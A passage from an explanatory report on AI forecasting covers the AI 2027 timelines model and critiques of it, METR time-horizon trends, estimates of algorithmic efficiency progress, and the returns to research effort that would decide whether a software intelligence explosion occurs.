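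With the bug fixed, the superexponential curve fits past horizons much better and the exponential curve fits the earliest ones worse. The AI Futures Project attributes the better fit largely to luck, because no one in the group had run the model backwards before publication. It gives little weight to the oldest horizons, which come from a separate set of very short tasks, and accepts that past data provide little evidence for superexponential growth. The case for the superexponential curve therefore depends almost entirely on the conceptual arguments.

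### Differences between the text, the graph and the code

In the benchmarks-and-gaps method, the published explanation did not match the code. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a logistic curve to AI scores on RE-Bench, which suggested that AI would match the best human experts in 2026. titotal found that the simulation never used this fit. It drew the date from ranges the forecasters set by judgement, which ran from September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and from August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic.

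The fit depended on a guess about where scores would level off. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed a ceiling of around 2.0, well above the 1.5 they expected from the best human, and reported that changing it made little difference. titotal pointed out that they had only tried ceilings above 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach the target. The AI Futures Project replied that the fit had informed the forecasters' judgement and that setting a ceiling by judgement was reasonable. It clarified the text, agreed that the RE-Bench step had little purpose and dropped it from the next model.

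The AI 2027 website also showed a graph of horizons rising along a superexponential curve on which, according to the caption, each doubling gets 15% easier. The curve was a simplified illustration that the AI Futures Project had drawn separately from the model, which used 10%. Long after titotal's critique, the group found that the graph's code had applied the 15% to doublings of the logarithm of the horizon instead of doublings of the horizon itself, and apologised.

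The graph mattered because Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, had publicly noted that new AI models landed close to the curve. The AI Futures Project argues that the mistake understated its case, because the curve rose faster in 2025 than a typical run of the actual model. It also acknowledges that the new results were mostly evidence of how fast horizons were doubling, and weaker evidence of whether the doublings were getting shorter.

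### Many curves through the same points

Even a curve that fits the data well may forecast badly. titotal fitted two superexponential curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's data. In the first, every doubling takes 8.4% less time than the last. In the second, growth speeds up more gradually and the horizon never becomes infinite. The two curves are almost indistinguishable over the existing data, but by 2030 the first gives an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

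titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend by giving more weight to some of the data than to the rest, while endorsing none of them. The table gives the dates at which each one reaches the 80% horizons that Jurkovic and Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need.

| Curve | 1.5 work-months | 10 work-years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve, including AI speed-ups | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
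| Exponential at the 2024–2025 rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gradually accelerating | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Exponential at METR's long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
| Logistic, levelling off at 10 hours | never | never |

The 2026 data are strong evidence against the two fastest curves. The 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was just over one hour in February 2026, far less than a work-month and a half, which is about 250 hours. The other four curves remain possible, and the AI Futures Project said it agreed with this part of the critique.

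### From August 2027 to November 2029

Lifland revised the model in May 2025, mostly in response to Johnson. The largest change accounted for diminishing returns to software research and delayed the median by 13 months. He also replaced the fixed chance of superexponential growth with one that rises with the horizon, which added about five months. Doubling times now shrank from the start in a quarter of runs, and began to shrink later in most of the others. titotal saw no reason for growth to start out exponential and then become superexponential, since the recent speed-up in METR's data could not be evidence for a switch that had not happened yet.

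Giving the 10% figure a range moved the median by only one month. Spreading values around the same centre usually has little effect on a median, so this small shift doesn't show that the parameter is unimportant. Lowering the figure from 10% to 5% has a much larger effect, delaying the 10-year horizon by 14 months in the first table.

The May changes moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to February 2029, and the later bug fix moved it to November 2029. The AI Futures Project says this is the net effect of addressing all the problems that titotal and Johnson found, along with a few of its own improvements. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

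### The doubling difficulty growth factor

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 keeps the same curve but describes it with a "doubling difficulty growth factor", d. Each doubling of the horizon needs d times as many orders of magnitude of effective compute as the one before. Growth in the model is exponential when d is 1, superexponential when d is below 1 and subexponential when d is above 1. AI 2027's 10% rule corresponds to a d of 0.9, and Lifland's median for the new model is 0.92.

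Because difficulty is measured in effective compute, d doesn't depend on how fast effective compute grows. A slowdown in chip purchases or a boost from AI research assistants changes that growth rate, and therefore the dates, but not d. The AI 2027 model similarly counted progress in months at the 2024 pace, then converted those months into calendar time.

Small differences in d still add up over many doublings. Going from 15 minutes to 10 work-years takes about 16 doublings. If effective compute grows steadily and the first doubling takes 5.5 months, those doublings take 4.3 years with a d of 0.92, 7.5 years with a d of 1 and 17 years with a d of 1.1.

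The full model is similarly sensitive. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Kokotajlo reports that switching to pure exponential growth, with his other settings unchanged, delays the predicted arrival of the automated coder by five years, to 2034. With the faster doubling time of about four months seen since 2024, exponential growth puts it in 2030. He doubts the other settings should stay the same, because assuming a different curve also changes his view of the horizon an automated coder needs.

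Thomas Kwa reports a wider range in his February 2026 note for METR. He found that changing d alone, out of the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters, could move the date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. His own eight-parameter model excludes superexponential growth in capabilities, yet its median date for 99% automation of AI research is 2032. If his other assumptions are roughly right, early automation doesn't require a d below 1. Any forecast that uses d should at least show its result with d set to 1.

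### What could pin it down

The horizons measured in 2026 do not determine the value of d. The AI 2027 simulation started in April 2025 with a horizon of 15 minutes. Without any speed-up from AI, exponential growth with a 4.5-month doubling time would have given an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes by February 2026, and the 10% rule about 78 minutes. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was slightly lower than both, but it nearly doubled when METR counted every short task as a pass. An eight-minute difference is far too small to detect with an estimate that depends so much on how short tasks are scored.

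The exponential and superexponential curves separate slowly at first. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and a d of 0.92, the superexponential horizon is 16% longer than the exponential one after one year, 2.5 times as long after two years and about 19 times as long after three. The top of the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is 12 times the bottom, so it could be almost three years before a single measurement could distinguish the curves. Measuring a series of models would distinguish them sooner, but METR's current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kokotajlo worried in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that METR would give up measuring horizons by 2027, because long tasks are expensive to build and time. Forecasters might then be unable to tell whether horizons were growing exponentially or superexponentially.

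Better measurements would also have to rule out other causes of faster growth. Kokotajlo leans against treating the speed-up since 2024 as a sign of superexponential growth, because other benchmarks sped up too and he has no theoretical reason to expect superexponential growth on those. He thinks it is more likely that growth sped up because companies rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, which they cannot keep doing at the same pace once it uses most of their training compute. If he is right, growth should fall back towards its long-run rate. If doubling times kept shrinking after that expansion slowed, that would be much stronger evidence for a d below 1, unless AI's own contribution to research explained the shrinking.

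The most direct test would compare AI models of different sizes built with the same algorithms, since d describes how horizons respond to effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues found a nearly straight line in such a comparison, which suggests a d of about 1, or slightly more given the flattening at the top. Both of their model families date from 2024, when even the best models had horizons of less than an hour, so the result is little evidence about tasks of weeks or months, where Lifland expects doublings to become much easier. Nguyen and Fithian found that horizons grew more easily below 30 minutes than above, which also conflicts with a constant d below 1, at least in that range.

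Forecasters could also avoid choosing a value for d. Kokotajlo would prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding, if researchers had measured it well every six months for several years. Forecasters could then estimate when AI will make every engineer ten times as productive, without guessing what horizon an automated coder needs.

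## How fast AI software becomes more efficient

Forecasts that measure progress in effective compute depend partly on efficiency progress, which is how much the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls each year, not counting better hardware. At 3× a year, a result that took 300 chips last year takes 100 of the same chips this year.

Published estimates of the yearly efficiency gain range from less than 1.1× to hundreds of times, partly because researchers use the same name for different quantities. Training efficiency concerns the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, while inference efficiency concerns the compute a finished model uses on a given task. Some researchers instead measure the price of a given level of performance, which also falls when chips get cheaper or sellers accept lower profit margins.

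### Training compute

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated training efficiency from 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They started from a scaling law, an equation that links a model's error in predicting text (L) to its number of parameters (N) and the amount of text it trained on (D):

L = a/N^p + b/D^q

Here a, b, p and q are constants estimated from the data. The researchers then let N and D grow by a fixed percentage each year, as if every later model were larger and had been trained on more text than it actually was. The fitted percentages measure how much extra size and data the newer methods are equivalent to. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so the two growth rates together give a rate for compute.

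In the preferred version of the equation, the compute needed for a fixed error halved every 8.4 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.7× a year, with a 95% interval of 1.8× to 6.3×. Of about 90 versions tried, the ten that best predicted results for models left out of the fit gave a similar median, 2.9× a year, but an interval of 1.6× to 256×. The range is wide partly because better algorithms and larger training runs arrived together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Parker Whitfill has argued that this overlap also inflates the estimate, by perhaps a factor of ten over the whole period. Correcting for that would leave a little over 2× a year.

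The 2024 estimate covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses finished models instead. It places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, where a model scores 50% on a benchmark if the model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Because many models were tested on several of the same benchmarks, the method can also compare models that have no benchmark in common.

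Their estimate of efficiency progress is about 6× a year, with a very wide interval. A rough check gives a similar figure. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, software added 0.30 units a year on this scale and compute added 0.27. If training compute grew 4.5× a year, software progress was equivalent to a 5.3× increase in compute each year. The rate is probably higher than the 2024 estimate partly because finished models also benefit from improvements made after pretraining.

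### Gains that appear only at large scale

Extrapolating the 2024 results gives a total gain of 22,000× between 2014 and 2023. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues warned that they had not observed a gain close to that size in their data. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find such a gain by experiment.

Researchers took a small modern language model, undid its improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements had each saved less than half the compute. Together they made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that was standard before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7×, so the improvements overlap. Published estimates for changes the researchers did not test, such as better training data, raised the total to about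 76×, which still left a factor of 290 unexplained.

Scale accounts for most of the gap. The team trained LSTMs and transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, at a range of sizes. After subtracting the error that no amount of training can remove, they found that the rest fell as a power of training compute, C:

- transformer: error proportional to C^(−0.093)
- LSTM: error proportional to C^(−0.067)

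The transformer's error falls faster as compute increases, so its advantage grows. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies the advantage by 10^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9× at a high target error to 29× at a lower one.

A second improvement, training smaller models on more text, also saves more compute at larger budgets. In 2022, researchers found that the standard recipe made large models too big for the amount of text they were trained on. It is unclear how many developers had followed that recipe. The table shows the estimated gains from 2012 to 2023 at a training budget typical of notable models in 2023.

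| Source of the gain | Size | Share of the total (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

Spread over eleven years, the total is 2.1× a year, while the improvements that help at every scale amount to only 1.09× a year.

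These figures depend on a long extrapolation. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 budget is at least tens of thousands of times the budget needed to train them. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller, the total would be 485× (1.8× a year), and if it were 25% larger, the total would be 35,860× (2.6× a year).

The 2.6-fold remainder probably underestimates the gains from improvements that work at any scale, because it leaves out training data and tokenizers, which split text into units for the model. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues put these at up to 3× and about 1.7×, but considered both figures too uncertain to include. Including both would raise the remainder to about 13×, or 1.26× a year. The study also stops in 2023, before companies began training models to reason at length.

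### What changes when compute stops growing

Part of the historical trend in software efficiency would disappear in a software intelligence explosion, because compute would no longer be growing. If developers invented nothing new and only trained the same modern design with more compute every year, its efficiency would seem to grow by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because the gap between the two widens with scale, but would not grow at all relative to an ordinary transformer. A forecaster who extrapolates a trend measured from an old baseline can therefore mistake growth that came from compute for software progress.

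Progress with fixed compute could still be faster than 1.09× a year, because a company with a large fixed budget gets the full benefit of a new algorithm that works best at scale. If a developer had still been training LSTMs on a 2023 budget, switching to the methods of 2023 would have gained the whole 3,360×. With about a millionth of that budget, the same switch would have gained about 20×. The rate at fixed compute therefore depends on the size of the budget and on whether researchers keep finding inventions like the transformer.

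Fixed compute could make such inventions harder to find. An idea that helps only at scale may look unimpressive in a small experiment, and large experiments use up scarce compute. Past gains also give little reason to assume a smooth yearly rate, since two changes produced 88% of them on a log scale. Progress at fixed compute might be slow for long periods, with an occasional jump.

The transformer's benefits depended less on compute growth than the alternative equation from Cunningham and colleagues implies. It already helped at 2017 compute budgets and helped more as budgets grew. If future inventions resemble it, holding compute fixed would slow software progress but not stop it.

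### The cost of running a model

The number of automated researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run depends on inference efficiency. A model of automated researchers therefore needs the rate at which inference efficiency improves, and the rate for training efficiency is only a proxy.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, inferred how efficiently AI models run from their prices between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied each model's price per token (a word or part of one) by the number of tokens it used on a benchmark, then estimated how fast the cost of a given score fell. Their main sample leaves out any model that cost more and scored lower than an earlier one.

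Costs fell by roughly 5× to 10× a year, and by 5.3× a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Profit margins should distort the estimate less for open-weight models, because any company can run them and sell access, and competition should keep prices close to costs. Costs for these models fell 4.6× a year. Dividing by 1.43 to allow for cheaper hardware leaves 3.2× a year for software, with a 90% interval of 1.5× to 6.8×.

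The hardware adjustment may be slightly too large. It assumes that costs fall 30% a year, but the title of the cited source refers to a 30% improvement in performance per dollar. That would mean dividing by 1.3, which leaves 3.5×.

The choice of models affects the estimate far more. The 3.2× figure uses only 35 price observations. When the researchers included all the open-weight models in their data, the result fell to 0.85×, meaning the compute needed for a given score rose slightly. They suggest that many developers were optimising for something else, such as speed. This is plausible, and a similarly selected sample gave 3.3× on a competition mathematics benchmark. Still, the 3.2× figure describes the most cost-effective models, not open-weight models in general.

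Developers can also use extra training compute to make a model cheaper to run. They can train a small model for longer than usual, or train it on the outputs of a larger one (distillation). By one estimate, cutting running compute tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. With a fixed stock of chips, a company would have to take that compute away from experiments or its AI researchers. Some of the measured 3.2× may therefore not be available in a software explosion.

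### Catching up and moving the frontier

Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls after someone has first reached it. Frontier progress is how fast better software improves the best model that a given large compute budget can produce.

One very high estimate of catch-up progress, 16× to 60× a year, comes from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI. Developers who are catching up have advantages that the first developer lacked. They know the result is possible, may know roughly how to get it, and can sometimes distil an existing model.

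Prices also fall at very different rates for different levels of performance. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that the cost of reaching scores in the highest range on GPQA Diamond fell 31× a year, while the cost for the lowest range fell 1.7×. An Epoch AI analysis of raw prices found declines of 9× to 900× a year across benchmarks and score levels. The fastest declines may last only briefly after models first reach a new level of performance, so forecasters should not extrapolate them over many years.

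Catch-up progress lowers the cost of running AI researchers at today's level, so a company can run more copies of them. Frontier progress produces better researchers, but each may need more compute. The cost of running the best available model on the benchmarks in *The Price of Progress* rose by 3× to 18× a year, because newer models were larger and reasoned at greater length. A company that always used its newest model for research could end up with fewer but more capable AI researchers on the same chips.

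### A rate for automated researchers

| Estimate | What it measures | Rate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, gains at every scale | Training compute, 2012–2023 | 1.09× | none given |
| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, all gains | Training compute at 2023 budgets | 2.1× | 1.8–2.6× (sensitivity test) |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining compute, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
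| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues | Running compute, 2024–2025 | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Training compute of finished models | about 6× | very wide |
| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, unadjusted | Price of a given score | 5–10× | varies by benchmark |
| Technical Governance Team | Catch-up progress | 16–60× | |

The largest differences between the estimates come from what each one measures. The 1.09× and 2.1× rates come from the same experiments and differ only in which gains they count. On GPQA Diamond, hardware and profit margins account for the whole gap between the 5.3× price decline and the 3.2× software rate. The catch-up figures include gains from advantages that frontier developers do not have.

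The differences between the estimates of 2.1×, 2.7×, 3.2× and 6× may be mostly noise. Their ranges overlap, and they cover different years and kinds of model. These estimates don't show that running efficiency improves faster than training efficiency.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* averages four rates on a log scale and gets 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. Running efficiency, at 3.2×, gets half the weight. The other half is split equally among the 2.7× estimate for pretraining, the 1.09× estimate for gains at every scale, and Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's 2022 estimate of 2.5× for image recognition.

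Including the 1.09× estimate seems questionable to me, because it leaves out gains that a company with a large fixed budget could still make. Dropping it and sharing its weight between the other two training estimates gives an average of 2.9×. Even this small change matters, because the rate is the numerator of r, the returns to research effort, and the paper finds that r adds more than any other input to the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. A central value between 2.5× and 3× looks reasonable, but forecasters should test the whole range.

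Chan and colleagues write that if AI did all the research, even the current pace of efficiency gains would expand the automated workforce 100-fold "over months or years". At a constant 2.5× a year, a 100-fold expansion would take 5 years. It would take 11 years at the bottom of the pooled range and a little over 2 years at the top. Even at 60× a year, the highest of the catch-up estimates, it would take more than 13 months. An expansion within months would therefore require efficiency progress to speed up, unless the fastest price declines were due to software improvements alone.

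## Returns to research effort

If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, efficiency progress would speed up only if the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, were above 1. In practice, r is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Most central estimates for software lie between 0.8 and 2, and nearly all of their ranges include 1.

### Why the threshold is 1

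The growth rate in the law of motion is A^(−β) · E^λ, so each time software quality A doubles, research effort E has to rise by a factor of 2^(β/λ), or 2^(1/r), to keep the growth rate constant. That factor is 4 if r is 0.5, 2 if r is 1, and 1.41 if r is 2.

With full automation and fixed compute, doubling A doubles the research workforce, whatever the value of r. The doubled workforce is more than enough to keep growth steady if r is 2, exactly enough if r is 1, and half the size needed if r is 0.5.

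When r is below 1, software quality keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Progress accelerates only while r stays above 1. Chan and colleagues point out that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches computational and physical limits, and that nobody knows how far away those limits are.

The claim that doubling A doubles the workforce is exact only if A measures inference efficiency. If A measures training efficiency, the claim also requires assuming that a system trained with twice the effective compute is worth twice as many researchers. Chan and colleagues call this assumption potentially questionable and note that existing estimates of r for AI research use training efficiency.

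### Evidence from the wider economy

The idea of returns to research effort comes from economics. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treated economic growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. In many industries, they found that the number was rising while productivity fell. Doubling the density of computer chips at the usual pace, for example, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

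"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" gives a central estimate of 3.1 for β in the US economy as a whole if λ is 1, which makes r about 0.32. Research effort would then have to double about three times for productivity to double once. Productivity still grew because the number of researchers kept growing. An r that low would rule out a software intelligence explosion, but AI software may be much easier to improve than the average industry.

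In an OECD essay also titled *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Clancy reviewed the debate that followed and found considerable agreement about what the data show. Economists disagree more about how to measure research effort, which is also a problem for the AI estimates.

### Dividing growth rates and fitting the equation

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of output by the growth rate of research effort. This works if both have grown exponentially for long enough. The growth rate of A is then constant, so the gain from extra effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas:

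λ · (growth rate of E) = β · (growth rate of A)

Rearranging gives r = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of E). US productivity (A) grew 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014 and research effort (E) grew 5.15%, so r is 0.27, close to the estimate from Bloom and colleagues' own method.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, recommend this method only for rough estimates. It can mislead when λ is small or growth is not steady. For example, if companies suddenly start hiring much faster, progress takes time to respond, so the division gives too low an r in the meantime.

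The other way is to fit the law of motion to a history of output and effort. The equation has three unknowns (λ, β and a constant of proportionality), so at least four measurements of A are needed to fit it. Erdil and colleagues add random fluctuations to the equation and look for the parameters that make the observed history most likely. Where data are scarce, they start from a broad prior for each parameter and update it on the few observations available.

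Even a long time series may contain little information about λ and β separately. Erdil and colleagues refitted the equation to 66 yearly observations from Bloom and colleagues' US data. Productivity and research effort had risen so closely together (correlation 0.974) that the 66 observations were only about as informative as three for distinguishing λ from β. The best fit had a λ of 1.33 and a β of 5.42, with standard errors of 0.82 and 2.51.

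The ratio r was easier to estimate precisely, but only on the assumption that this measure of research effort drives productivity. The best fit put r at about 0.25. When Erdil and colleagues resampled the data 100 times, six of the samples gave a negative λ, which would mean that more research slows progress. The standard error of r was 17.4 with those six samples included and 0.06 without them. The researchers found only weak evidence in the data that their measure of research effort drives productivity, and could not reject a λ of zero at the usual level of significance.

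Software quality and research effort have also grown together in AI, so the data can provide some information about r while leaving λ and β almost undetermined.

### Published estimates for software

Erdil and colleagues measured progress in computer chess by the Stockfish engine's Elo rating, a score based on game results. They used tests of how much play improves on faster hardware to convert rating gains into efficiency gains, with 100 Elo points equal to about a doubling of efficiency. They estimate r for chess at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

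This survey estimates r separately for each field, so later papers can quote very different values from it. Besides US productivity and chess, it covers several other areas of software that have too little data for any method except the Bayesian one. An average across those areas is a different quantity from the chess estimate, so a value from the survey means little without the name of its field.

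Two papers from Forethought, a research organisation, applied the idea to AI. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, compared how fast software improves in several domains with how fast research inputs grow, and arrived at a range of 1 to 4. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, used a central value of 1.2 based on computer vision.

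Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field (Chan and colleagues describe the measure as the number of unique authors). They had only an average growth rate of output for each field, not a yearly series, so they used the Bayesian method from the 2024 survey.

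| Source | Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | US productivity | 0.25 | standard error 0.06, if λ is positive |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 (95%) |
| Eth and Davidson | Several software domains | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 (90%) |
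| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | about 1.2 | 0.38–2.71 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Mainly running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 (95%) |

The AI estimates in the table are not fully independent. Two of them concern computer vision, and the three from Ho and Whitfill share a method and a way of counting research effort, so their agreement on values a little above 1 is only weak evidence for those values.

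Only the language-model estimate has an interval entirely above 1, and it depends on counting papers. Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring research effort at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. In log points, where growth of g a year means multiplying by e^g, OpenAI's staff grew by 0.85 a year (2.3×) and its compute spending by 1.3 (3.7×). Weighting compute at two-thirds, roughly its share of research spending, gives growth in total research effort of 1.15 a year. Software efficiency grew by about 1.1 a year, so r is 0.96.

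Changing the measure of effort halves r for language models, which takes it below the threshold. The weight on compute matters much less. Starting from OpenAI's 2024 budget of $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, Ho and Whitfill put compute's share at between 59% and 75%. Any share in that range gives an r between 0.93 and 0.99. This r measures the return when labour and compute grow together, so the return to labour alone, with chips fixed, would be lower.

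### What the two growth rates imply

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates r at 1.07 by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of the research workforce. For efficiency, it uses a pooled rate of 2.5× a year, or 0.92 log points. For the workforce, it uses 0.86 log points, the average of OpenAI's staff growth and a similar figure from Epoch AI for the headcount of AI companies. With this workforce estimate, r exceeds 1 if software efficiency grows faster than 2.4× a year.

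Published efficiency rates lie on both sides of that line. The table shows the r each would imply. The middle column uses the paper's central figure for growth in research effort, and the outer columns use the ends of its range.

| Efficiency gain per year | r if effort grows 1.9× | r if effort grows 2.4× | r if effort grows 3.2× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09× (training, gains at every scale) | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
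| 2.1× (training, all gains at 2023 budgets) | 1.2 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 2.7× (pretraining) | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.86 |
| 3.2× (running compute) | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 6× (finished models) | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 60× (fastest catch-up estimate) | 6.4 | 4.8 | 3.6 |

In the middle column, r runs from 0.1 to nearly 5. The rows with the lowest and highest rates are the least relevant to a frontier company with a large fixed budget, and the other four give values from 0.86 to 2.1. That range still includes both a feedback loop that fades and a fast explosion.

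The range for research effort has weaker support than it seems. Its upper end includes growth in experimental compute, and its lower end was chosen only to mirror the upper end around the central value, without separate evidence. The paper also cites a much lower figure, growth of about 23% a year in research and engineering staff across the sector. Dividing the central efficiency rate by that figure would give an r of 4.4. Frontier companies have grown much faster than the sector as a whole, and it is unclear whether they or the wider sector produced the efficiency gains.

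The staff figures and the training-efficiency estimates also cover different periods. The staff figures start in late 2022, when the release of ChatGPT set off a hiring boom, while most of the efficiency estimates cover the decade before. If research staff grew more slowly in that decade, dividing by the recent growth rate understates r.

### How long a tenfold speed-up would take

If r is above 1, the pace of AI progress could double within months or increase barely noticeably over decades. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, AI progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. The example uses a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which are averages of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates.

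As with time horizons, all the doublings together fit into T/(1 − q) months, where T is the length of the first doubling and q, the length of each doubling relative to the last, is 2^(−(λ−β)). In the equation, the pace of progress is inversely proportional to the time remaining before that limit. The pace is therefore ten times the original when 10% of the time is left:

months to a tenfold pace = 0.9 · T / (1 − q)

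The next table applies the formula to other values of r, keeping β at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

| r | λ | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time to a tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 0.74 | 121% | never |
| 1.07 | 1.08 | 95% | 7 years |
| 1.39 (Chan and colleagues) | 1.40 | 76% | 17 months |
| 2.1 | 2.12 | 46% | 7.5 months |

All the added values of r come from the published intervals. Ho and Whitfill's range for computer vision runs from 0.73 to 2.1, and their range for language models starts at 1.07. At an r of 0.73, the pace of progress would halve within 22 months and keep falling. Chan and colleagues report these intervals in a note and call the uncertainty substantial, but they give the 17-month figure in their main text without a range.

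The duration also depends on the separate values of λ and β, which the data barely constrain. Ho and Whitfill consider a λ above 1 unrealistic, but they hope that the ratio is reasonable even though the individual exponents are not. If the ratio is exactly 1.39, a tenfold pace takes 23 months instead of 17 with a λ of 1, and 44 months with a λ of 0.5. A lower λ is at least plausible, because Tiago Sequeira and Pedro Neves (2020) reviewed many economic studies and found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort, and Epoch AI used a λ of 0.4 for human labour in *GATE*.

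The time needed to reach a tenfold pace is proportional to the first doubling time. Chan and colleagues took a doubling time of 4.5 months, or 6.3× a year, from the study of finished models. Ho and Whitfill's figure for language models was 1.1 log points a year, or 3×, a doubling time of 7.6 months. With that doubling time and the original λ and β, reaching a tenfold pace takes 29 months. With the same doubling time but a λ of 0.5, it takes about six years.

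Someone who trusts the faster efficiency rate should also use it to estimate r. Dividing it by staff growth of 0.86 log points gives an r of about 2.1, and reaching a tenfold pace then takes only 7 months. Chan and colleagues combine a fast starting pace with returns estimated from slower progress, so their 17 months falls between the answers they would get by using either rate consistently.

### Sources of bias

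The most serious upward bias comes from compute, which grew alongside the research workforce and accounts for part of the measured software progress. Chan and colleagues conclude that r would be lower if compute were fixed or growing slowly. The two lowest rates in the table of efficiency gains suggest how large this bias could be, since r is 0.86 when the gains that depend on scale are included and 0.10 when they are excluded. The right value for a company with a large fixed budget is probably between these two values.

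Leaving out post-training makes estimates of r too low. Most estimates count only improvements in pretraining, but companies have also made large gains by training pretrained models further and giving them better tools. Those gains belong in the numerator of r.

Errors in measuring research effort can bias r in either direction. Ho and Whitfill's count of language papers leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision. A count of OpenAI's staff leaves out the academic research that OpenAI built on. If the number of omitted researchers grew more slowly than the number counted, total effort grew more slowly than measured and the true r is higher than estimated. Ho and Whitfill think the number of academic researchers probably did grow more slowly. A wider definition of the field can also introduce error, because many computer vision papers have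 nothing to do with language models.

Headcounts also weight every researcher equally. When companies hire quickly, new recruits may be less productive than existing staff. If so, effective effort grows more slowly than headcount, and the true r is again higher than the estimate.

It is harder to decide how to measure output. If quantity cannot replace quality in research, more capable AI would expand the effective workforce by more than the models assume, and the loop would be stronger than r implies. But Ho and Whitfill point out that if intelligence is the right measure of output, it has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute, which would lower r. Nobody has much data on how intelligence translates into research output.

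Finally, the law of motion may fail when progress is much faster than the few percent a year at which economists tested it. It sets no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so it predicts almost instant progress if the number of researchers rises fast enough. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a more realistic version, in which the current level of software limits how much extra researchers can achieve at once, but it is harder to estimate. The missing limit affects the predicted speed of an explosion more than whether r is above 1, and it makes the shortest durations in the table the least believable.

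### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill believe that researchers have got most of what they can from existing data, and that experiments are now the best way to learn more. They propose three:

- Measure how much software progress comes from better training data. Existing studies compare published models that differ in both data and algorithms, whereas an experiment can change one at a time. If data account for most of the progress, an explosion looks less likely, though AI could also help to filter data and create new training problems.
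- Give researchers randomly assigned compute budgets and compare how much they improve the software. This would show how far a shortage of compute holds research back.
- Test how well algorithms developed in small training runs work in large ones. If small tests predict large results reliably, automated researchers could make progress with cheap experiments.

Ho and Whitfill don't expect these experiments to settle the question. Testing whether an improvement works at the frontier takes a frontier-sized training run, which very few organisations can afford. One reader of the article on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that experiments would add much to existing machine learning research, and suggested studying what stops AI from automating particular research tasks.

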